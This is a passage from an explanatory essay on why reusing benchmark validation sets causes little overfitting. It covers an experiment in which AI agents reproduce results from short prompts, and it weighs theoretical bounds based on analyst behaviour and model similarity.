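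The reproducers received prompts of up to 128 tokens and no validation data. The researchers flagged a case if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule flagged all 38 cases of overfitting and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. False alarms are expected because a good strategy can also fail to fit into a short prompt, as happened on ImageNet.

Some prompts were long enough to hold the validation labels. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had cut the validation set to 200 images in ten classes. Recording those labels takes about 664 bits, and a 128-token prompt can carry about 2,100. But the reproducer couldn't have used the labels, because it didn't have the validation images. The test worked on this task because of that lack of access, and the length of the prompt may have mattered less.

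The overfitting in this experiment was also extreme. Ordinary overfitting of one or two points would fall well below both thresholds, so the 100% detection rate doesn't apply to mild cases.

### What the agents already knew

The guarantee for one-bit feedback covers the explorer's own models, but the one for short prompts is loose and covers only the reproducer's models. If the reproducer does as well as the explorer, the explorer's strategy probably had a short description too, but this is an inference. Concluding that short descriptions explain why human researchers overfit so little requires a further inference.

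Both guarantees also require that the agents have no other source of information about the validation set. If Claude had memorised the validation labels during its training, a short prompt could make it use them, and counting the bits in the prompt would miss almost all of that information. The same problem would affect an explorer that receives one-bit answers.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The explorers improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when prompts became very short. The researchers also gave some reproducers an empty prompt. These agents did about as well as the explorer's first model and never came close to its later ones, so the prompts must have supplied something the agents wouldn't have done on their own. The researchers report this check for six datasets, but not for CIFAR-10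 or ImageNet, two of the best-known benchmarks in the study.

An agent can also know a lot about a test set without having memorised any labels. Claude has presumably read many papers that report which methods work best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Arora and Zhang's referee isn't allowed to know about batch normalisation for this reason, whereas the reproducer understands "BatchNorm", which takes only a token or two. Separate holdout data wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because for most of the tasks the researchers made the validation and holdout sets by splitting a standard evaluation set in half. If the field has overfitted to the whole set, scores on both halves will be too high.

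The gene-expression task is the cleanest test in this respect, because the researchers generated the data themselves and no paper could have reported results on it. The reproducers matched all four of the explorer's best scores there with 32 tokens, though this is only one artificial dataset.

### Other explanations for the lack of overfitting

Researchers have proposed several other reasons why reuse does so little harm. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists overfitting among the common criticisms of benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi associate the book with Blum and Hardt's suggestion that developers behave much as they would under the Ladder. In the experiment with one-bit feedback, agents made good progress from those answers alone, which supports part of this explanation. The experiment doesn't show that people ignore the other scores when they can see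 them. The explanation is also weaker for benchmarks with many criteria.

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) derives bounds from assumptions about how analysts think. It models an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new answer and determines the next query. An analyst might gradually forget old answers or stay close to an initial opinion. Depending on how strong these tendencies are, the bounds range from those for fixed models to those for a worst-case analyst. The framework also covers gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Arora and Zhang object that nobody can really test whether researchers have short memories, and that the theory offers no way to detect overfitting when it occurs.

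*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same image, which is easier to measure. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models typically agreed in this way on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

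Similarity reduces overfitting because similar models tend to score above their true accuracy on the same samples. The union bound adds up the models' chances of a large gap between score and true accuracy as if no two models could have one at the same time, so it overstates the risk for similar models. For up to 257,397 fixed models with a true accuracy of 75.6%, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% probability that all their scores on 50,000 images are within one percentage point of that accuracy. Taking the observed similarity into account raises this number of models about fourfold.

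A fourfold increase adds only two bits, so it makes little difference when developers choose models adaptively. An exact accuracy on 50,000 images has 50,001 possible values, so one answer can lead to 50,001 different models and two can lead to 2.5 billion. Even a million fixed models therefore cover the possibilities after one answer but not after two. Mania and colleagues get a larger number of fixed models by assuming that every model is right on a set of easy images and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest. Their number is about 100 million, which is still too few for two answers. They concede that real models don't fit the assumption exactly, but expect the true number to be even larger as a result.

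They also prove a bound for adaptive choice that takes similarity into account. After 1,000 accuracies on 50,000 images, this bound could be about 17 points instead of 33. That would require every model the analyst might have built to agree with one of a limited set of reference models on about 99.98% of images. Even in an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, where the models were much more alike than on ImageNet, the average agreement was only 97.5%. Similarity surely helps, but the proof so far explains only a small part of the difference between the worst case and what happens in practice.

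These explanations can all be true, and the advantage of having many classes may add to their effect. Similar models and short descriptions may have the same cause, since most developers train on the same data with closely related methods and choose from a limited stock of techniques. Recht and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this workflow might produce few enough different models for an ordinary union bound to work, though their data gave little reason to prefer that explanation to the Ladder.
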